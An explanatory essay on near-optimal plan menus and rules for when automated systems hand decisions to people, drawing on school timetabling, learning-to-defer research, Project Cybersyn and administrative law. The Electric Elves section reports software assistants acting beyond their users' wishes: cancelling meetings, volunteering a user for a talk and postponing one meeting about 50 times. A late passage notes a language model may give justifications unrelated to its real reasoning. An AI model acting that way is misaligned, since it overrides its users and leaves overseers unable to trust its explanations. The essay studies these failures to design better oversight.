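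Energy researchers have found many different near-optimal designs for energy systems. *G-ORACLE* (2026), which presents a faster way to explore them, summarises several of these studies. Neumann and Brown searched an open model of Europe's energy system and found technologically diverse designs for renewable power within a small margin of the lowest cost. Some remained good when the researchers changed their assumptions about technology costs. Another team looked for designs near-optimal in each of several historical weather years. Sasse and Trutnevyte found that planners could trade some cost-efficiency for a fairer distribution among regions.

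These findings weaken the case for treating the cheapest energy plan as the only responsible one. A cost difference of a few per cent between two plans may be smaller than the error in the forecasts. But the studies concern plans in a model, so they do not show that officials choose better when they see a varied set of plans instead of one. Two American cities that redesigned their school timetables offer some evidence on that.

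### Boston's timetable

Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three schools in a morning. A 1990 policy required groups of schools to rotate through these times every five years, but nobody enforced it. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that by 2017 about 74 per cent of high-school students started before 8:00. Medical research links early starts to poor health in teenagers. Students from poorer families tended to have the worst times.

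The three Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) researchers had already redesigned the city's bus routes, which took 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million a year. The district then asked them to help with school start times. Its officials had been consulting the public since 2016 and had settled on four aims, which they wanted to achieve fairly: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-education students, and lower bus costs, with the savings going to classrooms.

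The software first estimated how easily one bus could serve any two schools at given start times. It then picked a random group of schools, found the best times for them while keeping the other schools' times fixed, and repeated this with new groups until the timetable stopped improving. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs by varying the weight on each aim, and the district chose one of the resulting timetables.

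By its own measures, the timetable was a large improvement. It would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. It would also have been fairer. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular period. Under the old timetable, 39 per cent of white students started then, and they were the only group for whom it was the most common slot.

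The Boston School Committee unanimously approved the policy behind the plan on 6 December 2017, and families learned their schools' new times the next day. The plan changed the start time at 84 per cent of schools. Seventeen schools would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*. One elementary school that had finished at 4:10 would finish at 1:55, so parents with ordinary jobs would have to find hours of extra childcare.

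Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*. Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. MIT team members noticed that most critics at one meeting came from wealthier areas, but the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan. It argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. The district shelved the new times about two weeks after the vote but kept the bus routes.

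This happened even though the district had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other outreach. Part of the problem was what it asked them. A survey of preferred times can show that most people like to start between 8:00 and 8:30, which would be very expensive for every school to do at once. A discussion of broad aims can show that people want teenagers to sleep longer. But a mother wouldn't learn from either that her five-year-old will start at 7:15. Goodman says the consultations did not explain these shifts well, and that families never had a chance to try out the model themselves. Bertsimas and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey had lower response rates at schools with more disadvantaged students.

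None of the four aims was to limit how far a school's start time would move. Brill had this kind of omission in mind, and here it affected most of the city. Even stated aims were not always met. The Henderson School teaches many children with serious medical needs alongside other students, and the district had promised to make exceptions for schools like it. Its start time still moved from 8:30 to 7:15. One father, whose three-year-old daughter uses a feeding tube and travels with a nurse, told the reporter that he couldn't see the logic.

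Boston had many alternatives, but only the researchers and officials could explore them. Families saw a single finished timetable. If they had seen others, they might have preferred one with smaller changes, though Goodman notes that this would have meant less equity. They would also have seen how expensive it was to please everybody. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that raising the community's satisfaction score by a single point could take dozens of extra buses and tens of millions of dollars. A set of timetables limited to a narrow range of costs might not have included one that most families liked.

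### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with its start times. He and Martin, this time with Zhen Lian, aimed for timetables that were "good enough" rather than the best, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works. They used a much simpler estimate of bus costs, so the software could produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston.

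The researchers narrowed more than a septillion possible timetables to a few thousand good ones. They then built a tool in an ordinary online spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes to set requirements and see the best timetables that met them. An official who wondered whether two schools could finish at the same time no longer had to arrange a meeting, wait for the researchers to change the model and meet again. The researchers' paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, argues that it was essential to make the officials and researchers less dependent on each other in this way.

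By April 2021 the district had chosen a timetable in which every school started at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time, so that their teachers could train together. A model that only minimised bus costs would have had no reason to arrange this. The timetable took effect that August, and SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* still lists the same three start times. (SFUSD is the San Francisco Unified School District.)

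The researchers put the transport savings at more than $5 million a year. In May 2021 the district expected about $3 million (SFUSD, 2021). The lower figure was a forecast, which may explain some of the gap.

INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the association that publishes the journal, reports that in a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary-school families and staff, a majority approved of the changes. This number may include everyone invited to take part, because a student poster by Patel (2023), *Surprise?*, analyses only 6,304 responses. Average satisfaction in those responses was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. It was 4.09 among parents whose school got their first choice of time, 2.73 among those who got their second and 1.84 among those who got their third. Parents were mostly judging the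 time they received, so the survey provides little evidence of whether they approved of how the district chose it.

It is tempting to conclude that the tool made the difference between the two cities, but a lot else differed too:

- California had passed a law in 2019 that required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. San Francisco had to comply by July 2022, so keeping the old timetable was not an option. Boston could simply drop its plan.
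- Because of the pandemic, San Francisco's schools had not used their old timetables for over a year. Many families had already lost the routines that Boston's parents were defending.
- San Francisco made smaller changes. Of the 127 schools in the district's breakdown, 48 kept their old time and 15 moved by an hour or more. In Boston, 22 schools would have moved by two hours or more.

The tool may partly explain the smaller changes, since it let officials see how much disruption each option would cause. The changes may also have been smaller because many San Francisco schools already started close to one of the three times. Moving to three standard times does not by itself prevent opposition. When Philadelphia did so, parents, teachers and principals felt blindsided, according to WHYY's *Philly schools finalize new bell schedule running counter to doctors*. This comparison is also imperfect,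 because Philadelphia moved many high schools earlier.

It is also unclear how much families took part in San Francisco. UVA Darden and INFORMS describe policymakers and district leaders using the tool, while a later paper that Martin co-wrote also mentions principals and parents. The district announced the new timetable less than three months before it took effect, whereas Boston's families would have had nine months' notice. The survey came a year after the decision and covered only elementary and K–8 schools, which teach children up to about 14 (SFUSD, 2022). The case is good evidence that officials can use a large set of near-optimal plans to reach a decision and carry it out, but much weaker evidence that such a set gives the public more say.

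### Asking for a timetable in conversation

Principals and parents may find even a spreadsheet hard to use if they don't know which boxes to tick. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested chatbots that could do this work for them. The test used ten San Francisco schools with three possible start times each, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 timetables. The chatbot asked about a person's concerns, turned the answers into mathematical requirements, ran the optimization software and proposed a timetable. If the person objected, the chatbot tried again.

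In the experiment, chatbots also played the human stakeholders, such as a principal whose families dread an earlier start. Each had a hidden formula that scored every timetable, so the researchers could check whether a conversation had reached that stakeholder's best one. Of nearly 3,500 conversations, 65 per cent did, compared with 17 per cent when the stakeholder tried to explain everything in one message and received a single proposal.

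The difference supports Brill's view that planning should involve several proposals, because a stakeholder who sees a concrete timetable can point out what is wrong with it. Chatbots with specialised instructions and tools also found better timetables in fewer exchanges than general-purpose ones, which sometimes made modelling errors that nobody in the conversation would notice. The specialised chatbots' advantage shrank with newer language models.

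But a simulated principal's preferences follow a fixed formula. A real principal may form hers as she goes along, and may come to prefer whichever timetable the chatbot describes most favourably. The experiment also gave each stakeholder a private conversation about the whole district, so ten principals could each leave with their ideal timetable and still disagree about all ten schools.

### Limiting people to well-scored actions

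In these examples, people choose one plan and keep it for years. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies people who make a series of decisions. At each step, an AI system scores every possible action, and the person may choose only among those that score close to the best.

The researchers tested this with 1,600 people who played a computer game about a wildfire. The forest is a board of 100 tiles, some of them burning. At each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the remaining fires may spread to healthy tiles nearby. The AI system, which had learned the game beforehand, gives each burning tile a score between 0 and 1. If the best tile scores 0.90 and the margin ε is 0.10, the player can pick any tile that scores at least 0.80. The others appear faded and do not respond. (The system also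 adds a tiny random boost to the lower scores, so that small changes in ε have small effects.)

When ε is 0, the player has almost no choice and the AI system in effect plays the game, while at 1 the player can choose any burning tile. The best results, meaning the fewest tiles catching fire, came from values between about 0.08 and 0.12. Players with this narrow choice did 29.65 per cent better than those who chose freely, and 2.31 per cent better than the AI system by itself.

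By those two percentages, if the AI system alone lost 40 tiles, people with the narrow choice would lose about 39, and people who chose freely would lose between 55 and 56. The system alone would therefore achieve about 94 per cent of the improvement over free choice. Human choice added the rest, but only after the system had removed most of people's mistakes.

The experiment is therefore evidence for limited choice and against free choice in tasks like this one. When people could pick any tile, they did much worse than the AI system. They did best when they could correct its small errors of judgement but couldn't make large ones of their own. Players never had to accept or reject a recommendation, so they didn't have to work out when to trust the system, which people often find difficult. The system narrowed the options for every decision, unlike systems that hand only certain cases to a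 person.

The advantage over the AI system is small, and the researchers picked the best margin from dozens after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate a small difference. Still, several nearby margins also beat the AI system, so the result is probably not due to chance. Straitouri and colleagues call the task a toy game and recommend testing the method on real decisions.

A more important limit is that everyone in the game shares one aim, to have fewer tiles burn, and the score measures exactly that. The players could help because the AI system sometimes chose the wrong tile. Brill, however, was worried about a score that leaves something out. If one tile had contained a village and the system had no data on it, the system might have faded the tile that a player most needed to reach. A narrow margin protects people from their own errors only as far as the score reflects what they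 care about.

The researchers' proposed method for setting the margin has the same limit. Their algorithm tries a margin from each of several ranges, discards the ranges that give poor results, divides the remaining ones in half and tries again. With enough trials, it should find the margin with the best average result. This works for a game that people can play thousands of times. A city can't try thousands of school timetables, and even if it could, the algorithm would still compare margins only by the measured result. If people could no longer improve on the choices of a better AI system, the best margin would be 0, so anyone who values choice for its own sake would have to set a minimum margin separately.

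### Who writes the menu

People who choose from a list of plans depend on whoever drew it up. Suppose an official wants the depot next to the houses. He could offer the council five plans that all use that site but differ in the size of the building, the type of buses and the number of staff. The plans would look varied, and all five could be within 5 per cent of the lowest cost. The councillors could choose freely among them without deciding where the depot should go.

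A menu of plans can leave out options that people care about without anyone being dishonest, because the software can only search for differences that the model records. If the model does not include noise, a quiet depot site will appear on the menu only if it also differs in something else, such as its location or the length of the bus routes. Modelling to generate alternatives therefore assumes that plans which differ in the model will also differ in the ways that people care about. That assumption is reasonable for depots but less so for home care, where two plans with the same hours and cost may differ only in whether the carer is kind.

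The way plans are presented can steer people too. The Boston researchers' comparison of several timetables labels the one the district chose "Optimal". The label is accurate given the chosen weights, but a member of the public could easily take it to mean the other timetables were mistakes.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes a broader objection, that collecting individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithmic system. It examines San Francisco's school assignment software, which places children using each family's ranked list. A family can rank the schools it is offered but cannot use the list to ask for a better school nearby or a different way of assigning places. Similarly, a menu of timetables lets people choose a start time but not a larger bus budget, which might matter more to them.

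One remedy is to ask people what they care about before the search begins. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) combines the search with multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for judging options against several stated values. If residents mention noise, the software can look for plans that differ in noise. But Boston also asked people about their values first, and they noticed what upset them most only when they saw the timetable. A department would probably have to ask both before and after showing people some plans.

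A longer menu makes steering harder, but it is also harder to use. In Heitzig and Potham's toy model, people make more mistakes as the menu grows. San Francisco officials had thousands of timetables to choose from, but they could filter them in a spreadsheet, starting from what they cared about instead of reading a long list. With ten schools and three possible start times, for example, fixing the times of three schools reduces the 59,049 possible timetables to 2,187, and fixing seven leaves 27.

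Filtering has its own bias, because the tool has to decide which of the remaining timetables to show first. If it shows the cheapest, people who add few requirements will end up close to the plan the model would have picked anyway. The people with the most time and confidence will add the most requirements, much as they would in a public meeting.

Goodman also suggests a tool for people who are unhappy with the result, which would show a family or neighbourhood how changing its outcome would affect everybody else. Boston's district gave parents advice about after-school programmes and transfers, but no way to ask for a different time at a single school. With such a tool, a parent at the Henderson School could have asked what it would take to keep the 8:30 start. The answer might have been one more bus, or an earlier start for three other schools. Either way, the school committee would have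 had a specific request to accept or refuse, and would have had to give its reasons.

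## Rules for when the system should hand a decision to a person

A school committee can consider a few requests like that one, but a department with thousands of home-care applicants can't have an official review every case. If software settles most of them, the department needs a rule for deciding which ones go to an official.

### Comparing the system with the official

The simplest rule compares expected losses. Suppose the system would be right about a case with probability *p*, and an official would be right with probability *h*. A wrong decision costs *L*. Consulting the official costs *c*, which covers her time and the applicant's wait. If the system decides, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If the official decides, it is (1 − *h*)*L* + *c*. The system should hand the case over when

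(1 − *h*)*L* + *c* < (1 − *p*)*L*, which simplifies to *p* < *h* − *c*/*L*.

Suppose an official is right 90 per cent of the time and costs 50 to consult. If a mistake costs 1,000, *c*/*L* is 0.05, and the system should hand over every case in which its chance of being right is below 0.85. If a mistake costs 200, the threshold drops to 0.65. A case with *p* = 0.75 therefore goes to the official when a mistake costs 1,000 (an expected loss of 150 instead of 250) and stays with the system when a mistake costs 200 (50 instead of 70).

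If consulting her were free, the system would hand over the decision whenever *p* < *h*, as in the off-switch game with equal gains and losses. A larger *L* raises the threshold towards *h* but never past it, so under this formula the system never hands a case to somebody less accurate than itself, however serious a mistake would be.

### Overconfident systems and busy officials

The formula requires the system's true chance of being right, but the system can only estimate this. Suppose it reports 0.90 when its true chance is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.85, it keeps the case, for an expected loss of 200, although handing it over would have reduced the loss to 150. If its scores are always 0.10 too high, it wrongly keeps every case with a true chance between 0.75 and 0.85.

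A department can test for this by checking a random sample of decisions, including ones with high scores. If the system is right in 80 per cent of the cases it scored at 0.90, the department can lower those scores to 0.80. But a score that is correct on average can still be wrong for particular groups. Suppose 1,000 applicants all have a score of 0.90, and the system is right in 95 per cent of the 800 urban cases and 70 per cent of the 200 rural ones. It makes 900 correct decisions, as the score implies, so the department finds nothing wrong. Yet officials should decide all 200 rural cases, and leaving them to the system adds 30,000 to the expected loss.

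Officials' time is also limited. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each week, a mistake in any of them costs 1,000, and *p* is spread evenly between 0.55 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.85 would send 750 cases to officials. If they have time for only 250, the department should lower the threshold to 0.65. The formula would give the same threshold if each consultation cost 250 instead of 50. The extra 200 is the value the department would have gained by spending the same hour on the next case in line.

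Sending all 750 anyway could be worse than sending 250. If rushing lowered the officials' accuracy from 0.90 to 0.75, the average gain from handing over a case would be zero. With 250 cases and no rush, the average gain would be 250 per case.

When stakes vary, the cases the system is least sure of are not always the best ones to hand to a person. Handing over a case saves (*h* − *p*)*L* − *c* on average, where *h* and *p* are the probabilities that the person and the system decide correctly, *L* is the loss from a wrong decision, and *c* is the cost of the person's review. If *h* = 0.90 and *c* = 50, the saving is 10 for a case with *p* = 0.60 and *L* = 200, but 50 for one with *p* = 0.80 and *L* = 1,000.

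### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An early version of this reasoning appears in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research about programs in which either the user or the software can take the next step. His example was LookOut, which read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then open her calendar and draft an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

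Horvitz assigned a value to each action, both for when the user wants the appointment and for when she doesn't. The software, LookOut, takes the action with the highest expected value. Suppose a right guess is worth 1, a wrong guess is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.9 either way because it interrupts her a little. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that she wants the appointment is below 10 per cent, act if it is above 90 per cent, and ask in between. If she is concentrating on something else, so that asking is worth only 0.7, it should ask only between 30 and 70 per cent.

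Horvitz also studied when LookOut should offer help. People took longer to be ready for help when a message was long, so the program waited longer before offering it. If the user ignored a question, the program displayed an apology and disappeared without making an appointment. Doing nothing is a safe response to silence in a calendar program, but in home care it may leave somebody without help.

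LookOut's users could change the values or set the two thresholds themselves, which was reasonable because the mistakes and the interruptions both affected them. In public decisions, the department pays *c* and the applicant suffers most of *L*, but the department usually picks the numbers. It might set *L* at 200, the cost of repeating an assessment, even though a wrong level costs the applicant 1,000. A case with *p* = 0.75 would then not reach an official.

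Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly is implicitly assuming certain costs. An auditor could use this to check a department that has never published *L*. Rearranging the formula gives *L* = *c*/(*h* − *t*), where *t* is the threshold. If consulting an official costs 50, the official is right 90 per cent of the time and the threshold is 0.65, the department is treating a mistake as if it cost 200. Applicants could then dispute that figure.

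### Learning whom to trust with which case

A single value for *h* leaves out a lot of variation. An assessor who has visited a woman's home may be an excellent judge of whether she can manage the stairs but a poor judge of how two of her medicines interact. A system that hands over every decision that is difficult for it may send the assessor some that are even harder for a person.

In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains the system on both the cases and the decision-maker's past decisions so that it can learn which cases the person decides better. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a training method that, given enough data, provably approaches the best division of cases between the system and the person.

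During training, the system either answers each past case or passes it to an expert, and receives a penalty that depends on the result. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) defines the penalty for choosing expert *j* as β*ⱼ* for asking, plus α*ⱼ* if the expert is wrong. Setting α*ⱼ* to *L* and β*ⱼ* to *c* gives the handover formula, except that *h* can differ for every case and every official.

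The usual training methods can't directly minimize the number of mistakes, because they improve a system by small adjustments and need a penalty that changes smoothly, while a count of mistakes jumps from 0 to 1. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. With a poor substitute, a system can score well in training and still hand over the wrong cases. A surrogate loss is called consistent if minimizing it also produces the best possible handover decisions.

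Recent work extends this guarantee to a choice among several experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) proves it for a system that selects among experts who each charge a known fee. The method in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates how likely each answer is and makes a separate estimate for each expert. The total training error is the sum of the errors in these estimates. This would be useful to a department, which could inspect the estimate for each official and see which one was off.

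But these guarantees apply only to cases drawn from the same population as the training data. They do not cover a department that trains its system in cities and then uses it in rural areas. They also do not show that dividing the work between the system and people improves decisions in a real office.

A language model that drafts replies to applicants could follow the same rule, but *p* is harder to define because a letter, unlike a funding level, can be partly right. It might give the correct amount but the wrong deadline. Fluent writing is no evidence that *p* is high, so somebody has to decide which faults count as errors and check a sample of letters for them before the model's confidence can be interpreted.

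### The records this training needs

To learn when an official decides better than it does, a system needs data on the facts she had in each past case, what she decided, and what the right decision was. Agencies usually have the first two but often lack the third, because nobody finds out how an applicant placed at level 3 would have done at level 4.

Treating the officials' own past decisions as the right answers makes every official correct by definition, so *h* = 1. With *c*/*L* = 0.05, the threshold then rises from 0.85 to 0.95, and the system sends people many cases that it would have decided better. The system also learns to copy the officials' mistakes. A panel that reassesses a sample of cases without seeing the original decisions would give a fairer standard, but it would be expensive.

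Small samples also make an official's accuracy hard to estimate. If a panel reviews 100 of her decisions and agrees with 90, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.84 to 0.96. The threshold for sending her a case then lies between 0.79 and 0.91. Estimating accuracy separately for stairs, medicines and memory would take hundreds of reviewed decisions per official.

The records of an official's accuracy should also come from the conditions in which she will work. She may be right 90 per cent of the time when she decides alone, but less often when she sees the system's recommendation and tends to accept it. Once the system starts to divide the work, she sees only the cases it sends her. Her record on the other cases goes out of date, so the department would have to keep sending her a few of them at random.

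### Office assistants and slow replies

All these rules assume that the person answers. Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, shows what can happen when she doesn't. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how each member of a research group had a software assistant called Friday. It rescheduled meetings when its user was late, put her forward for presentations and ordered her lunch. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000.

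An early version of Friday learned from examples which decisions to leave to its user. It then waited indefinitely for her answer while her colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had Friday make the decision itself after five minutes without an answer. When one user didn't answer in time, his Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give.

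Some failures did not come from the time limit. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples, and another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. But the time limit had a basic flaw. Friday asked its user because its own judgement was unreliable, and that judgement was no more reliable after five minutes without an answer.

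Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a planned sequence of actions. Friday could ask, wait, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again, and finally decide. To compare plans, it took the expected quality of a decision at each moment, subtracted the harm caused by waiting until then, and weighted the result by the chance that an answer would arrive at that moment.

The same calculation works for home care. Suppose a patient leaves hospital on Friday and needs a care plan. The system has a 75 per cent chance of choosing correctly, the official from the earlier examples has a 90 per cent chance, and a mistake counts as a loss of 1,000. Under the basic formula, the system would hand the case to the official. But the official has only a 60 per cent chance of answering by Friday. If she doesn't, the patient spends a weekend without help, which counts as a loss of 100, and then the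 system decides anyway.

- **The system decides at once:** the expected loss is 250.
- **It asks, and decides after the weekend if nobody answers:** the expected loss is 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 400 = 250, so asking gains nothing.
- **It arranges a week of temporary help for 20 and asks:** if the chance of an answer rises to 90 per cent, the expected loss is 20 + 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 300 = 185.

The official's judgement is worth waiting for here only because the department can make the wait less harmful. The department should look for temporary measures that reduce the harm before it concludes that there is no time to ask the official.

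With the new method, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months and never repeated those four mistakes. Their remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. In simulations with randomly generated groups of decision-makers, the best plan transferred control more than once in 70 per cent of cases. If waiting did almost no harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable person and leave it there. If the harm grew quickly, it was better to give that person a brief chance to decide before the software took the decision back.

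This evidence comes from a small group of researchers, some of whom had built the system. They knew their assistants well enough to work around them, and some users came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late. The model also treated any answer from a user as correct. That is reasonable when the question is whether the user will attend a meeting, but an official with a large caseload could answer quickly and get it wrong.

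### Chile's grace period for factories

Project Cybersyn, which Chile's government began to build in 1971, also used a time limit. The manager closest to a problem had the first chance to solve it, and if they didn't solve it in time, it went to more senior people instead of to a machine. The British management theorist Stafford Beer and a Chilean team designed the system to help President Salvador Allende's officials, who were struggling to keep track of the many firms he had nationalised.

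Eden Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* describes how Chile's Project Cybersyn was supposed to work. Each firm sent production figures by telex once a day to a computer in Santiago. Engineers had chosen about five important measures for each operation and set an acceptable range for each. The software discarded any figure within its range. If a figure fell outside it, the software warned only the firm's government-appointed manager, who had a set time to fix the problem in his own way. If he failed, the alert went to a committee for his industry, and from there to senior managers at the state development agency.

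The length of the grace period determined how much freedom the firm had. One simple way to set it is to decide each day whether to wait another. If *q* is the chance that the firm solves the problem that day, *S* the cost of outside intervention and *D* the cost of another day's disruption, waiting is worthwhile as long as *qS* is greater than *D*. For example, if intervention costs 1,000 and disruption costs 200 a day, the firm should keep the problem as long as it has better than a one-in-five chance of solving it that day. Unlike the handover formula, this rule does not require knowing how often the manager is right in general.

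Little evidence suggests that firms ever got their grace period. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean software team, told Medina that his office sent each day's results to the agency's telex room without notifying the managers. Medina's later book differs slightly, according to *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a reader's notes on the book, which say that staff alerted the firm, the telex room and the project's director at the same time. In both accounts, the firm had no time to deal with a problem before the agency heard about it. The notes add that the results came back too late to catch problems early, so even a real grace period might not have helped much.

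By May 1973 Cybersyn included more than a quarter of the nationalised industries, but the government regularly used only its telex network. *Project Cybersyn*, an article Medina adapted from her book, describes how the network helped officials direct fuel and supplies during a truck owners' strike in October 1972. Beer estimated that it carried about 2,000 messages a day during the strike. A military coup ended the project in September 1973. Cybersyn's design for local discretion is therefore interesting, but there is little evidence that it works.

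The grace period was weak because it relied on people in Santiago not acting on information they already had. According to the notes, Medina remarks that a member of the telex staff could have undone the safeguard with a short walk to another office. A modern department could protect a grace period better by having the software alert only the local assessor at first, and head office when the time runs out. It would also have to decide whose discretion to protect. Beer wanted workers to run Cybersyn, but the warnings were for managers, and according to the notes ordinary workers played no part.

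### What an agency may delegate

None of these rules settles whether a machine should have the power to decide in the first place. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in American administrative law. Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does about drugs or aircraft but may come to pursue their own aims, and courts have spent decades working out the conditions for doing so. Caputo writes about using AI to regulate AI and calls his analysis preliminary, but several of the conditions would also suit decisions about benefits and timetables.

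Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit on major questions. For home care, "allocate packages well" would be too vague, but an auditor could check "give people with the same assessed needs the same level, within this budget." Caputo also suggests that some matters may be unsuitable for delegation, such as the thresholds for critical AI risks and the military use of autonomous AI. He thinks people may have to design these, or at least closely direct them, because lives depend on them.

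Procedure can partly make up for a lack of expertise. A judge may be unable to tell whether an agency's scientific conclusion is correct, but she can check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons. Agencies must also publish proposed rules and respond to comments, which brings in local knowledge and makes the final rules more legitimate. Caputo would hold AI systems that help to govern to the same requirements. He considers delegation desirable as well as necessary, because Congress could not do all this work itself and would be a worse legislature if it tried.

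The analogy is weakest on the duty to give real reasons. A language model can write a persuasive justification that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning will eventually reveal more about the model than courts can learn about an agency. They may, but until then, a department that accepts the model's explanation has not independently checked its reasoning.

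The law doesn't offer a fixed boundary either. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that give them their powers. But administrative law can offer a way to argue about the boundary in public. It also shows that people can keep a decision without doing all the work. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system does the research and proposes a risk threshold, and an accountable person accepts or rejects it.

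### Decisions reserved for people

A government could draw up a list of decisions that only a person may make, whatever the system's accuracy. The usual candidates are decisions that nobody can reverse and those that turn on a moral disagreement. Here is how such a list compares with the formula when an official is right 90 per cent of the time and costs 50 to consult:

| Decision | System's accuracy *p* | Cost of a mistake *L* | Who decides under the formula | Who decides under the list |
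|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a woman permanently into residential care | 0.95 | 100,000 | System | Official |
| Approve a walking frame | 0.70 | 1,000 | Official | Either |
| Correct a misspelt address | 0.80 | 50 | System | Either |
| Decide how much a family carer's needs should count | Undefined | Undefined | No answer | Elected body |

Under the formula, the system should decide about residential care, but under the list, an official should. By the formula's figures, giving that decision to the official raises the expected loss from 5,000 to 10,050, and a larger *L* would widen the gap. High stakes alone therefore don't justify the list's rule. A defender of the list has to explain why the official should decide despite being less accurate.

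Part of the answer is that the 0.95 figure may deserve little trust. Once the woman has moved and sold her house, nobody can find out whether she would have managed at home. The same is true of everyone else who moves, so the department has no good way to measure the system's mistakes.

The pattern of mistakes matters as well as the number. Among 1,000 such decisions, officials would make about 100 mistakes, for many different reasons. A system that averages 50 might make around 50 every time, or it might have a 5 per cent chance of a fault that makes all 1,000 wrong. The department could correct reversible decisions after finding the fault, but if they are irreversible, it may reasonably leave them to officials and accept more mistakes on average to avoid the risk of getting every decision wrong.

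Both arguments support caution more than they support leaving the choice to an official alone. The department could instead require the system and the official to agree before anyone moves. Suppose the system wrongly recommends a move for 5 per cent of the people who should stay at home, and the official does so for 10 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong for only 0.5 per cent. But some people who need to move will have to wait. If the system misses 5 per cent of them and the official misses 10 per cent, again independently, the two will agree on moving only 85.5 per cent. If the official approves whatever the system recommends, wrongful moves rise back to 5 per cent. To prevent this, she would have to record her own view before seeing the system's.

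If the woman is entitled to a decision from a person who can answer for it, better error rates do not meet that requirement. The official's involvement then has value even if it makes the decision no more accurate, and the formula leaves that value out. Electric Elves had a simple way to handle such requirements. Its users could forbid particular actions outright, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and Friday then looked for the best plan among those that remained.

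Moral disagreements are a different problem because, as with the school's start time, nobody can measure *p* or *h* until somebody has set the weights. A department could train a system to predict what most officials would say about family carers, and the system might be right 95 per cent of the time. That accuracy would not show that the officials' opinions are fair, which is a reason to keep the question away from the software. Individual caseworkers should not decide it either, because if one thinks daughters ought to look after their mothers and another disagrees, two families in the same position will get different help. An elected body should set the weight, and the system can then apply it.

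A long list of reserved decisions may also leave officials less time for the cases where their judgement would help most. In the earlier example, officials had time for 250 of each week's 1,000 cases. If reserved decisions took up 100 of those places, the system would have to decide 100 cases that officials would have decided better, adding about 22,000 a week to the expected loss.

The list must also be based on how a decision affects someone's life, not on whether the law allows an appeal. A refusal of home care can legally be reversed, but an older woman who falls while she waits for the review may never live at home again. Delay can do similar harm. If a reserved case sits in an official's queue for three months, the applicant has in effect been refused help without anyone deciding to refuse it. Any rule that reserves a decision for a person should therefore specify what help the applicant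 gets until that person decides.

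## Whether officials use their power to overrule the system

Reserving a decision for an official does little for an applicant if the official approves whatever the software recommends. Most laws on automated decisions assume that officials will do more than that. In practice, officials in welfare offices, prisons and police stations seldom change a recommendation, but this low rate of disagreement is hard to interpret.

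### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception is the most useful to governments.

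An agency can argue that Article 22 does not apply once an official signs the decision. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the law professor Alejandro Huergo says Article 22 "has a big hole" for software like RisCanvi, which advises prison staff but does not bind them. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, which held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It is less clear how far this applies to a score that an authority calculates for its own staff.

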